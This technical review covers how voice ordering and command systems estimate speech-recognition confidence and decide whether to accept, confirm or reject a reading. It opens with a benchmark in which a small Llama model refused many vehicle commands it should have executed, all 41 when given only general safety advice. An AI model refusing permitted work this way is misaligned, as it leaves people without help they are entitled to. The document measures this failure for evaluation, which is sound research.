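In 161 scenarios, the right decision was something other than "execute". The most important error is to execute anyway, which is equivalent to committing an order the system should have held.

| Model | Right decision, all scenarios | Wrongly executed, of 161 | Confirmation cases recognized, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 (3.7%) | 0 |
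| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 (13.7%) | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 (1.2%) | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 (1.9%) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 (1.2%) | 19 |

The smallest Llama model wrongly executed fewer commands than the larger one partly because it refused so many, including 17 of the 41 it should have carried out. When Afroze and colleagues gave it only general safety advice, it wrongly executed none but refused all 41 of those. A low rate of wrong actions is therefore of little use without the rate of wrong refusals.

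GPT-4o and the Gemini models did much better, and most of their mistakes were choosing the wrong kind of hold. But none reached zero, and Afroze and colleagues conclude that an independent layer of code should check permissions and the state of the vehicle before the system acts. The test doesn't measure how well such a layer would work, so the best evidence for it comes from the customer-service experiments.

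The scenarios are synthetic, and the researchers chose the right answers themselves. The mix of scenarios doesn't match drivers' everyday commands, so the 1.2% error rate isn't the share of real commands that would go wrong. With only two errors in 161, the true rate for scenarios like these could plausibly be as high as 4%.

For ordering systems, the test's biggest limitation is that it assumes perfect transcription. The text "fifty nuggets" gives a model little sign that the customer said "fifteen". *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) used live speech, passing 30 driving commands through Whisper to a language model, but it scored the models on whether they agreed with a simple keyword rule, not on whether they were right.

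### Purchases through home voice assistants

In January 2017 a San Diego television station reported that a six-year-old girl in Texas had ordered a doll's house and cookies through her family's Echo. The family hadn't turned on any purchase controls, according to the BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*. A presenter then said on air, "I love the little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'", and Echos in viewers' homes were reportedly activated and tried to order doll's houses too. The number of completed purchases is unclear. Fortune (2017) mentions "a handful" of people whose devices placed accidental orders, while Gizmodo describes devices trying to place orders.

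The device evidently got the words right in both the girl's order and the cat food order that the advert started. The problem was who had said them, so better speech recognition wouldn't have stopped either order.

Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes a four-digit code that buyers must speak to "confirm purchases or prevent accidental orders". Customers have to turn the code on themselves, whereas voice purchasing was on by default in 2017. They can also limit purchases to recognized voices, but according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, that limit doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books.

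Requiring a code prevents orders by a television or by a child who hasn't overheard the code. It helps much less when the system mishears the product, since an owner who isn't listening closely can give the code and confirm the wrong cat food. Amazon also offered free returns for accidental orders of physical goods, Gizmodo reported, but a restaurant doesn't have that option with a cooked burger.

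### Check digits in warehouses

Warehouse workers who collect goods for orders often wear a headset that tells them where to go and what to pick. According to Zebra, which sells such equipment, the worker reads out the last few digits of the label at each shelf, and the system gives the number of pieces to take only if the digits match the expected location. Lucas Systems' *Voice Picking Introduction* describes the same check and adds that some warehouses have workers read digits from the product itself.

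These digits are stronger evidence than a "yes", which a worker could just as easily say at the wrong shelf. If the worker reads out two random digits from the end of the label, a wrong shelf has a one in a hundred chance of matching. Workers might memorize the digits and say them without looking, but a warehouse can change them. Infor's *Voice Check Digit*, a manual page for warehouse software, explains that managers can import a new set.

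Recognition errors also do less harm here. If the recognizer gets a digit wrong, the result almost certainly won't match, and the worker has to try again. This works because the warehouse system has the right digits before the worker speaks. An ordering system has no correct answer to check against, so when a customer repeats "fifteen", the recognizer can return "fifty" a second time.

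## Where confidence scores come from and how far they can be trusted

An ordering system has to estimate how likely each reading of a customer's speech is to be correct, and it usually starts from the probabilities that the recognizer calculated while choosing its words. These probabilities are only modestly helpful. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested nine recognizers in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* and found that about half of the words with low scores were correct and about half of the wrong words had high scores.

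### Word lattices

Older recognizers kept a lattice, a network of the word sequences that might fit the recording. Each path through the network is one possible sentence and has a probability. Suppose a lattice contains four paths:

- fifty nuggets: 0.40
- fifteen nuggets: 0.35
- fifteen nugget: 0.20
- fifty nugget: 0.05

The recognizer calculates a word's posterior probability by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that contain it. "Fifteen" gets 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 and "fifty" gets 0.45, even though the most likely single path contains "fifty". *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, by Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, gives a similar example in which the speaker said "I'm doing fine". The most likely path was "I do inside", with all three words wrong. Taking the most likely word at each position gave "by doing fine", with one error.

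Lattice posteriors tend to be too high because a lattice contains only a fraction of the sentences the speaker might have said. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013) gives this explanation and adds that developers correct the scores afterward, for example with a decision tree that maps each raw score to a more realistic one.

### Softmax probabilities and entropy

Most current recognizers have no lattice of this kind. Whisper, for example, produces its transcript as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token depends on the text before it, so the possible transcripts branch like a tree and don't rejoin. Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence…*, explain that this branching makes it hard to get good word posteriors by adding up the probabilities of paths.

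Instead, the usual score comes from the step at which the recognizer chose the token. The network gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a raw number z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

Suppose the logit is 3 for "fifty" and 1 for "fifteen", and every other token is unlikely enough to ignore. The probability of "fifty" is then e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88. This probability is the simplest confidence score.

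Softmax probabilities also tend to be too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to how networks learn. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by assigning higher probabilities to the correct answers, so it becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

The top probability also leaves out how the rest is distributed, which entropy takes into account. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation…*, describe several entropy scores, of which the simplest is

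confidence = 1 + Σ p_i log_V(p_i)

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all tokens are equally likely. The recommended version is more sensitive to small probabilities. On audiobook recordings, it was 1.5 to 4 times as good as the top probability at detecting wrong words, by one common measure.

Entropy is less suited to confusions between two quantities. Suppose "fifty" has a probability of 0.6 in a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. If forty other tokens share the remaining 0.4 equally, the simple entropy score is 0.69. If "fifteen" has the entire 0.4, the score rises to 0.90, although "fifty" is no more likely to be right.

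### From tokens to items

A recognizer might write "fifty" as two tokens, "fif" with a score of 0.99 and "ty" with a score of 0.62. There are several ways to combine them into a score for the word:

| Method | Score for "fifty" | Result with a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.805 | Accept |
| Minimum | 0.62 | Ask |
| Product | 0.61 | Ask |
| Last token | 0.62 | Ask |

Researchers don't agree on the best way to combine token scores into a word score, and it seems to depend on the kind of score. Laptev and Ginsburg got their best results with the product for top probabilities and the minimum for their recommended entropy score. The mean is a poor choice for quantities, because "fifteen" and "fifty" differ only in their endings and a confident beginning can hide a doubtful ending. The product penalizes long words, so a "cheeseburger" made of four tokens that each score 0.95 gets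 only 0.81.

Matching tokens don't guarantee a matching word, either. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a recognizer that writes "go morning" for "good morning". A token-by-token comparison counts "go" as correct because it matches the first piece of "good", so a model trained on such comparisons would learn to give the wrong word a high score.

The same problem arises when a system combines words into an item. If "fifty" scores 0.63 and "chicken" and "nuggets" each score 0.99, the mean for "fifty chicken nuggets" is 0.87, and the system accepts the doubtful quantity. Keeping separate scores for the product, the quantity and each modification, and treating the item as doubtful if any of them is too low, is safer.

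A recognizer's confidence scores cover only whether it transcribed the words correctly, so they can miss errors in interpreting the order. When IBM's parser attached "two" to the waffle cone instead of the scoops, the words were right, so a recognizer could have given every one of them a high score.

### Calibration

Scores are perfectly calibrated if, of all the readings with a score of p, a share p is correct. To measure how far a system is from this, Guo and colleagues sort its predictions into groups by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each group:

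ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m, and n is the total. Suppose a system has produced 100 readings:

| Average score | Readings | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 (90%) | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.07, so the scores are off by seven percentage points on average. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.10. It can be much larger than the ECE because most readings have high scores, and the doubtful readings that a threshold is supposed to stop are in smaller groups that count for less in the average.

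Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfident scores. The developer divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_V / T))

With T = 2, the logits for "fifty" and "fifteen" become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability of "fifty" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The developer chooses T using recordings that have known transcripts and weren't used to train the recognizer. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, this scaling reduced an image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

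"Fifty" still has the highest probability after scaling, so the transcript doesn't change. A system with a threshold of 0.80 would now ask about this reading, but also about every correct reading whose score had fallen below 0.80. When there are only two candidates, scaling with T = 2 and keeping the threshold at 0.80 stops the same readings as leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 0.94.

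A calibration temperature may also stop working when conditions change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data became less like the training data. A restaurant that chose its temperature using audio from a quiet morning could therefore get badly calibrated scores during the lunch rush.

### Why calibrated scores may not find errors

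Suppose a recognizer gets 80% of readings right and gives every reading a score of 0.80. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the right readings from the wrong ones. Suppose another recognizer gives every correct reading 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. Its scores are far too high for the wrong readings, but a threshold of 0.985 catches every error.

In *Bi-Directional Lattice Recurrent Neural Networks for Confidence Estimation*, Li, Ness and colleagues (2018) measured the two properties separately on telephone conversations in Georgian. For calibration they used normalized cross entropy, which is 1 for perfect scores, 0 for scores no more informative than the recognizer's overall accuracy, and negative for worse scores. Remapping the lattice posteriors with a decision tree raised it from −0.198 to 0.276. Their measure of separation stayed at 0.9081 because the remapping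 didn't change the order of the scores.

For a fixed threshold, separating correct from incorrect recognitions matters more than calibration. Calibration becomes important when a restaurant wants to weigh the chance of an error against the burden of asking the customer to confirm, because the score must then be an accurate probability.

### A test of nine recognizers

Kuhn and colleagues ran 90 three-minute English recordings through eight commercial services and Whisper. For each transcript, they chose the confidence threshold that best balanced precision (the share of words below the threshold that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that fell below it).

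| Recognizer | Word error rate | Average best threshold | Precision | Recall | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
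| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

The last column shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct word has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

Even with a separation of 0.87, a threshold can stop almost as many correct words as wrong ones, because wrong words are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 words are wrong and a threshold catches 45 of them. If it also stops 4.5% of the 920 correct words, it raises about 41 false alarms.

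The best thresholds differed between recognizers, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean the same thing from each. Google's average score was 0.94, as high as Deepgram's, though Google had twice the word error rate. A restaurant that changes recognizers would therefore have to set its threshold again. The best threshold also varied across transcripts within each recognizer, most of all for Whisper, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

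In practice the scores would probably do worse than this. Kuhn and colleagues could choose the best threshold for each transcript only because they already had the right answers, and their recordings had fairly good sound. But many words in an order, such as "can I get", don't affect the ticket, so a system can ignore low scores on them.

Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether the scores helped people correct transcripts. They had 36 native German speakers, mostly students and researchers, edit Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings, which they could not replay. Each person used three versions of the editor. The first highlighted nothing, the second highlighted about 4% of the words, and the third highlighted every word with a score below 0.99, which was 13–21% of the words.

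Participants reduced the word error rate by 47% with no highlighting, 48% with the moderate amount and 45% with the most. These differences could easily be due to chance. Highlighting affected where people looked, since in the moderate version the odds that they changed an error were 2.6 times higher if the editor had highlighted it, but they didn't make more corrections overall. Of the 16 people who commented on the highlighting, 10 found it irritating and 7 came to ignore it.

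The result suggests that merely marking doubtful words on an order screen would achieve little. It doesn't show that asking a customer about a doubtful item would fail, because the editors had to keep up with continuous speech and look for errors throughout the transcript, while a customer who hears "Was that fifty nuggets?" only has to answer one question.

### Words missing from the transcript

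A recognizer scores only the words it writes, so a word it leaves out has no score. If a customer says "cheeseburger, no onions" and the recognizer writes only "cheeseburger", that word may score 0.99, and no threshold would stop the order. Kuhn and colleagues had to exclude 7,489 missing words from their calculations, so the recall figures above cover only errors that could have a score.

Some lattice-based systems did represent missing words. Mangu and colleagues lined up the paths of a lattice and added a "null word" wherever some paths had a word and others didn't. If paths without "no onions" had a total probability of 0.6, the null word would get that probability, and the system could detect that something might be missing.

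Qiu and colleagues trained a model to do something similar for a newer Google recognizer, by predicting how many words were missing from each gap in the transcript. In one example, the recognizer dropped the street name "upsal" from an address and wrote "absolut" for the next word, "at". A model trained only to score words gave "absolut" a confidence score of 0.62, while one also trained to predict missing words gave it 0.24. The lower score would trigger a question about the right part of the address, although the missing word still had no score.

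A recognizer can also learn to leave a visible gap. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, trained the smallest version of Whisper to write a placeholder where it would otherwise have made an error or left something out. They rated transcripts by the share of correct words minus a penalty for errors, with a placeholder costing about half as much as a wrong word. (They based that discount on the preferences of 42 listeners.)

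On clean audiobooks, the trained model raised the rating from 0.860 to 0.881, while replacing Whisper's low-scoring words with placeholders raised it only to 0.865. The trained model's advantage was much larger in noise, with a gain of 0.27 when the noise was as loud as the speech. If an ordering system's transcript showed "cheeseburger" followed by a placeholder, the system would have good reason to ask whether the customer wanted any changes.

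### Whisper's scores in noise

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a medium-sized version of Whisper on 400 sentences at 29 noise levels. The noise had the rhythm and pitch range of speech but no words. They called a token overconfident if it was wrong but had a confidence score of at least 0.7.

When the noise had at least three times the power of the speech, 11.1% of all tokens were overconfident. To reduce this, Huo and colleagues trained a small network to pick out tokens likely to be overconfident and apply a temperature to each. The share fell to 6.6%, and the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036.

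After calibration, the scores were barely better at separating right tokens from wrong ones. Huo and colleagues measured this with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts the same percentage of wrong tokens as it rejects of right ones. It was 28.8% before calibration and 27.8% afterwards. At that threshold, the system would still accept more than a quarter of the wrong tokens and question more than a quarter of the right ones.

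| Noise level | ECE before and after | Overconfident tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Speech 3 to 10 times as powerful as noise | 0.041, 0.034 | 5.0%, 3.9% |
| Speech 1 to 3 times as powerful | 0.036, 0.046 | 5.0%, 3.9% |
| Noise 1 to 3 times as powerful as speech | 0.038, 0.076 | 5.1%, 3.8% |
| Noise 3 to 10 times as powerful | 0.057, 0.052 | 8.1%, 5.4% |
| Noise 10 to 32 times as powerful | 0.112, 0.061 | 12.7%, 7.6% |
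| Noise 32 to 63 times as powerful | 0.240, 0.135 | 22.4%, 10.2% |

Calibration got worse when speech and noise had similar power. The network had trained only on much noisier recordings and could only lower scores, so it presumably lowered some that were already about right. This matters for restaurants because the heavy noise in the distance tests by Saini and colleagues falls mostly in that range. A drive-through would need a calibrator trained on its own noise levels.

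Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations before their analysis, so their results don't show what confidence scores Whisper gives to words it hallucinates from the sound of an idling engine.

### Newer ways to estimate confidence

A developer can train a second model to predict whether each recognized word is correct, instead of adjusting the recognizer's probabilities. To get training data, the developer runs the recognizer on recordings with known transcripts and labels each word it outputs as correct or wrong.

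In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) used a copy of Whisper as the second model. The copy receives the audio and the finished transcript, and a new final layer gives each token a confidence score instead of predicting the next token. A word's score is the score of its last token. They trained the copy on about 1,700 hours of English from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings.

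The large version separated right words from wrong ones better than Whisper's softmax probabilities on all nine test sets. The separation score rose from 0.783 to 0.922 on clean audiobooks and from 0.694 to 0.898 on recordings of dinner parties. The dinner parties are more relevant to a restaurant, since Whisper had a word error rate of 25.5% on them. The gain was much smaller on political speeches, from 0.736 to 0.773.

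It also worked with another company's recognizer. On a harder set of audiobooks, that recognizer's own scores had a separation of 0.862, while the large copy reached 0.938 without any further training. This is useful for services that return only text. *Confidence Estimation for Black Box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) notes that text alone is very little to base a confidence score on. But a second large model has to process the audio after the recognizer has finished, while the customer waits. A version small enough to run quickly reached 0.821, which was worse than the other company's own scores.

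*Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, July 2026) takes an approach that needs much less computation. Many recognizers use beam search, which develops several possible transcripts at once and keeps the one with the best total score. That transcript can include a token that was the second choice at its own step. Such a token can't have a probability above 0.5, even when it is correct, so softmax scores can be too low as well as too high.

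The estimator uses each word's score, rank and number of tokens, along with the total scores of the words before and after it. It has only about 400 parameters and adds less than a tenth of a millisecond per utterance. The table compares the estimator's word scores with softmax scores from the same recognizer.

| Recordings | ECE, softmax and new | Maximum error, softmax and new | Separation, softmax and new |
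|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 1.7%, 0.4% | 17.9%, 8.2% | 0.931, 0.899 |
| Audiobooks with noise | 2.5%, 0.6% | 24.8%, 5.6% | 0.926, 0.891 |
| Dinner parties | 10.8%, 3.4% | 23.6%, 7.5% | 0.828, 0.829 |
| Common Voice, without training on it | 23.8%, 18.6% | 47.2%, 32.8% | 0.792, 0.778 |

Calibration improved on all four sets, but separation got slightly worse on three and stayed the same on the fourth. The two estimators were tested with different recognizers, so their results aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that the copy of Whisper processes the audio again and can find new evidence, while the beam-search estimator only reuses numbers the recognizer already calculated.

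The Common Voice results also show how much the training data matters. After Jia and Van hamme trained the estimator on 20,000 recordings from that collection, the ECE fell to 2.3% and separation rose to 0.891. A restaurant chain would probably benefit similarly from training an estimator on its own orders, though someone would first have to transcribe them.

### Scores from speech-to-speech models

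A speech-to-speech model has no separate recognizer to supply confidence scores. A different model writes OpenAI's optional transcript, so a score for that transcript wouldn't measure how well the voice model interpreted the customer's speech. It is unclear which current services give developers any probabilities from the voice model. A restaurant should check with the provider whether they are available before designing a confirmation step that relies on a score threshold.

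*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three signs of confidence in language models: token probabilities, statements such as "I am 80% sure", and behaviour such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another, so a threshold chosen for token probabilities wouldn't suit stated percentages. The same applies to a language model used as the parser in a chain.

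Token probabilities, when available, have an advantage over a recognizer's scores. The probability of the token "15" as the quantity in a tool call depends on how the model interpreted the order as well as on the sound. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that token probabilities may be less reliable for recent reasoning models. One likely reason is that if a model decides on fifty while reasoning, it can then copy that number into the tool call with a probability close to 1.

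A developer can ask any model to state its confidence, but the answer may reflect a style of speaking learned in training, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026). *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites mixed research. In one study of models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, particularly on multiple-choice questions. Another argued that such training encourages overconfident answers because it penalizes expressions of uncertainty.

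The system can also run the same audio through the model several times and compare the results, which requires no probabilities. If four out of five runs produce fifteen nuggets and one produces fifty, the system can mark the quantity as doubtful. This takes five times as much computing, and it doesn't help if the model mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" every time.

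## Choosing when to accept, ask or reject

The best threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with asking a question. Under some plausible assumptions, a restaurant should ask about a $4 item unless the system is at least 97% likely to have recognized it correctly, and should almost always ask about a $200 order.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a reading has a probability p of being right. Acting on a wrong reading costs the restaurant L, which includes the wasted food and the time it takes to make a replacement. Asking costs c, mostly in time, and corrects a wrong reading with probability r, the repair rate. The average cost of each choice is then:

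- Accept: (1 − p)L
- Ask: c + (1 − p)(1 − r)L

Asking is cheaper when (1 − p)rL > c, so the system should ask whenever p is below

1 − c/(rL)

Say a question costs $0.10, a wrong item costs $4 and asking corrects 90% of wrong readings. The threshold for accepting a reading without asking is 1 − 0.10/(0.9 × 4) ≈ 0.972. If a reading has a 95% chance of being right, accepting it costs $0.20 on average and asking costs $0.12.

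The table keeps the cost of a question at $0.10. All the figures are assumptions, and a restaurant would need to estimate its own.

| Cost of a wrong reading | Repair rate | Ask when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 (a sachet of sauce) | 0.9 | 0.444 |
| $4 (a burger) | 0.9 | 0.972 |
| $4 (a burger) | 0.35 | 0.929 |
| $200 (a catering order) | 0.9 | 0.9994 |

The more a recognized order would cost to make, the higher its confidence score needs to be before the system accepts it. For example, "fifty nuggets" needs a higher score than "fifteen nuggets".

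The threshold falls when the repair rate falls, because questions take up time and fix little if customers miss most of the mistakes the system asks them about. With a repair rate of 0.35, asking about the reading that has a 95% chance of being right costs $0.23, which is more than accepting it costs. More wrong orders reach the kitchen when the repair rate is low, so the restaurant would probably gain more from improving the question than from improving the threshold.

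The formula treats each reading separately, but one question can cover several. Suppose an order has six $4 items, each with a 98% chance of being right. None of them is below 0.972, so the system wouldn't ask about any of them individually. Reading the whole order back would still save 6 × 0.02 × 0.9 × $4 ≈ $0.43 on average, which is worthwhile if the read-back costs $0.20. (This assumes that customers catch mistakes in a list as well as they do in a single question.)

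The burden a question places on users is hard to measure because it includes annoyance as well as time. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) cites earlier studies in which making users confirm everything reduced their satisfaction without necessarily helping them complete more tasks.

### When asking spoils a correct reading

Asking can also do harm. If the customer answers too quietly, or the recognizer turns "yeah" into "no", the system may discard a reading that was right. Let s be the chance that this happens to a correct reading, and K the cost when it does. Asking now costs an extra psK on average, and the threshold becomes

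(rL − c) / (rL + sK)

Suppose s is 0.02 and the customer drives off without the burger, which also costs $4. The threshold for the burger falls from 0.972 to 0.951. If the system loses a correct $200 order the same way, the threshold for that order falls from 0.9994 to 0.978. If the system instead asks again after an unclear answer, at a cost of $0.50, the threshold for the large order stays at 0.9994. Asking about expensive orders is therefore much safer if an unclear answer never deletes anything.

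Asking for confirmation can make a system reject a correct reading far more than 2% of the time. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) analysed conversations with Higgins, a system that guided people through a virtual city by asking what they could see. When Higgins had the correct reading and asked a short question such as "Red?", users failed to confirm 33% of the time, and Higgins then treated the reading as wrong. Skantze suggests that users often didn't realize they were being asked a question.

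### Accept, confirm or ask again

The cost formula is closely related to a much older rule from Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, for systems that can either classify an input or reject it, for example by passing it to a person. Under this rule, the system rejects an input whenever its most likely interpretation has a probability below a fixed threshold. If the probabilities are exactly right, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejected inputs.

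Chow's rule matches the cost formula when the repair rate is 1, meaning that every rejected input ends up correct. The threshold is then 1 − c/L, or 0.975 for the $4 burger. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the way the share of rejected inputs changes with the threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, 3% of readings scored 0.97 are wrong, so a restaurant could estimate its error rate just by counting the readings at each score.

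When an ordering system doesn't accept a reading, it can ask the customer to confirm it ("Was that fifty nuggets?") or discard it and ask the customer to repeat the order. Discarding makes sense when the reading is probably wrong, since the customer would otherwise have to say no and then repeat the order.

Suppose asking again costs $0.30 on average, including the risk of mishearing the second answer. For the $4 burger with a repair rate of 0.9, the cheapest choice is to ask again when p is below 0.5, confirm between 0.5 and 0.972, and accept above that. With a repair rate of 0.35, confirming catches so few mistakes that it is cheapest only between about 0.923 and 0.929, so it is hardly ever worth doing if the customer can simply repeat the item.

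Commercial systems use a similar arrangement. Genesys, which sells software for customer-service bots, describes a rejection threshold and a separate confirmation threshold, below which the bot asks whether it understood correctly.

Skantze also included implicit confirmation, in which the system repeats the reading while moving on, as in "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?" He measured every cost in syllables, because the total number spoken was the best predictor of how satisfied users were. The data came from 16 people and 2,007 utterances. Putting his estimates into his formulas gives these ranges of p for each action:

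| What the system heard | Reject | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can see a mailbox" | Below 0.11 | 0.11–0.76 | 0.76–0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| "I can see a two storey building" | Below 0.71 | Never | Never | Above 0.71 |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | Below 0.47 | 0.47–0.96 | Never | Above 0.96 |

Accepting a wrong destination added about 262 syllables to the conversation, because the system might guide the user all the way there, so the system needed high confidence to accept one. The number of storeys ruled out few locations, so it was never worth asking about. Implicit confirmation did badly because users left 82% of the wrong readings uncorrected. Skantze didn't test a system that used these thresholds, and using them would change the conversations and therefore the estimates.

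If an employee does the checking, they may not have time to check every doubtful reading. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, worked out which cases to review when reviewers never make mistakes but can handle only a limited number. For a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error are equally bad, the best cases to review are those where the probability of "yes" is closest to 0.5, because the system's guess is wrong nearly half the time. This rule would suit a decision such as whether a sound came from a customer or a passing truck.

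When items have different prices, though, the employee should start with the largest expected loss. A $4 burger with a 60% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.4 × $4 = $1.60, while a $200 order with a 98% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.02 × $200 = $4. The employee should therefore check the $200 order first if a check is equally likely to correct either one.

### Fitting thresholds to data

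Developers have often set thresholds without calculating costs. Some chose an arbitrary figure such as 0.3, and others assumed that accepting a wrong reading is twice as bad as rejecting a right one. In *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) proposed estimating the costs from conversations instead. *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) details an experiment with RoomLine, a system for booking conference rooms.

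In the experiment, 46 people held 449 conversations with RoomLine, which rejected anything with a score below 0.3. Bohus counted how many correct and incorrect pieces of information the system accepted per turn, separately for three kinds of question. He then used logistic regression to estimate how much each count raised or lowered the log odds of a successful booking. These weights serve as the benefits and costs. For questions about details such as the start time, the value of a threshold was

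2.53 × correct pieces per turn − 3.56 × incorrect pieces per turn

At the original threshold of 0.3, the system accepted 0.72 correct and 0.25 incorrect pieces per turn, for a value of 0.93. In a simulation, raising the threshold to 0.61 reduced these to 0.66 correct and 0.17 incorrect pieces and raised the value to 1.06, the highest of any threshold.

| Kind of question | Weight of a correct piece | Weight of an incorrect piece | Best threshold |
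|---|---|---|---|
| Open, such as "How may I help you?" | 0.58 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Yes or no | 3.39 | −0.62 | 0 |
| Specific details | 2.53 | −3.56 | 0.61 |

A threshold of 0 means the system should never reject an answer to that kind of question. For yes-or-no questions, any threshold from 0 to 0.6 worked about equally well, because most answers had high scores. Bohus got the same three thresholds when he optimized for short conversations instead of successful ones.

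The weights for incorrect answers to open and yes-or-no questions were so uncertain that the true value of either could be zero. But the best thresholds stayed the same when Bohus repeated the analysis on each half of the data. His model predicts that the new thresholds would raise the success rate from 82.75% to 87.16%, but he didn't run RoomLine with them to check.

RoomLine accepted or rejected each user turn as a whole. In one example, a user asked for a room that would hold forty people and had a network connection and a projector. The system recognized all three requirements correctly but gave the sentence a score of 0.14, so it rejected them all. Someone ordering for a family would be especially likely to have this problem, which is another reason to keep separate scores for each item and quantity.

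### Learning when to confirm

NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, learned from experience which answers to confirm. Singh and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns which ones lead to a reward. NJFun needed an activity, a place and a time of day from the caller. It could choose whether to confirm each answer, and whether to ask an open or a more specific question.

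To make learning possible with few conversations, Singh and colleagues reduced each situation to seven features, including which answer NJFun was working on, whether the recognizer's confidence was low, medium or high, and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. This gave 62 possible situations, 42 of which offered a choice of two actions. A policy specifies one action for each of those 42 situations, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies, too many to test individually.

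In the training stage, 54 people held 311 conversations with a version of NJFun that made these choices at random. A conversation earned a reward of 1 if NJFun ended up with exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. Singh and colleagues counted how often each action led from one situation to another, then calculated the value Q of taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

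R is the immediate reward, P is the estimated probability of moving to situation s′, and the last term is the value of the best action in s′. For example, if confirming a place recognized with low confidence led to more successful conversations than moving on, confirming would have the higher Q, and the final system would always confirm in that situation.

NJFun learned mainly to confirm answers with lower confidence, but the cutoff varied. It confirmed the activity unless confidence was high. For the place and time, it sometimes accepted answers with lower confidence without confirming them, depending on how it had asked and how the call had gone so far.

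In 124 conversations with 21 new people, the share that were completely successful rose from 52% to 64%. This increase was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.059), but the improvement on a measure that gave partial credit was. Users didn't rate the new version higher.

The improvement came on people's third to sixth tasks, where success rose from 46% to 69%. On their first two tasks, success fell from 66% to 55%, though that drop could be due to chance. This is a concern for restaurants, where some customers will be new to the system and few will place several orders in a row.

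The 52% baseline is also weak, since that version chose at random. Singh and colleagues used the training conversations to estimate how simpler policies would have done. The policy that always asked open questions and always confirmed came closest to the learned policy, and the difference between the two wasn't significant. Each estimate was based on only 5 to 15 conversations.

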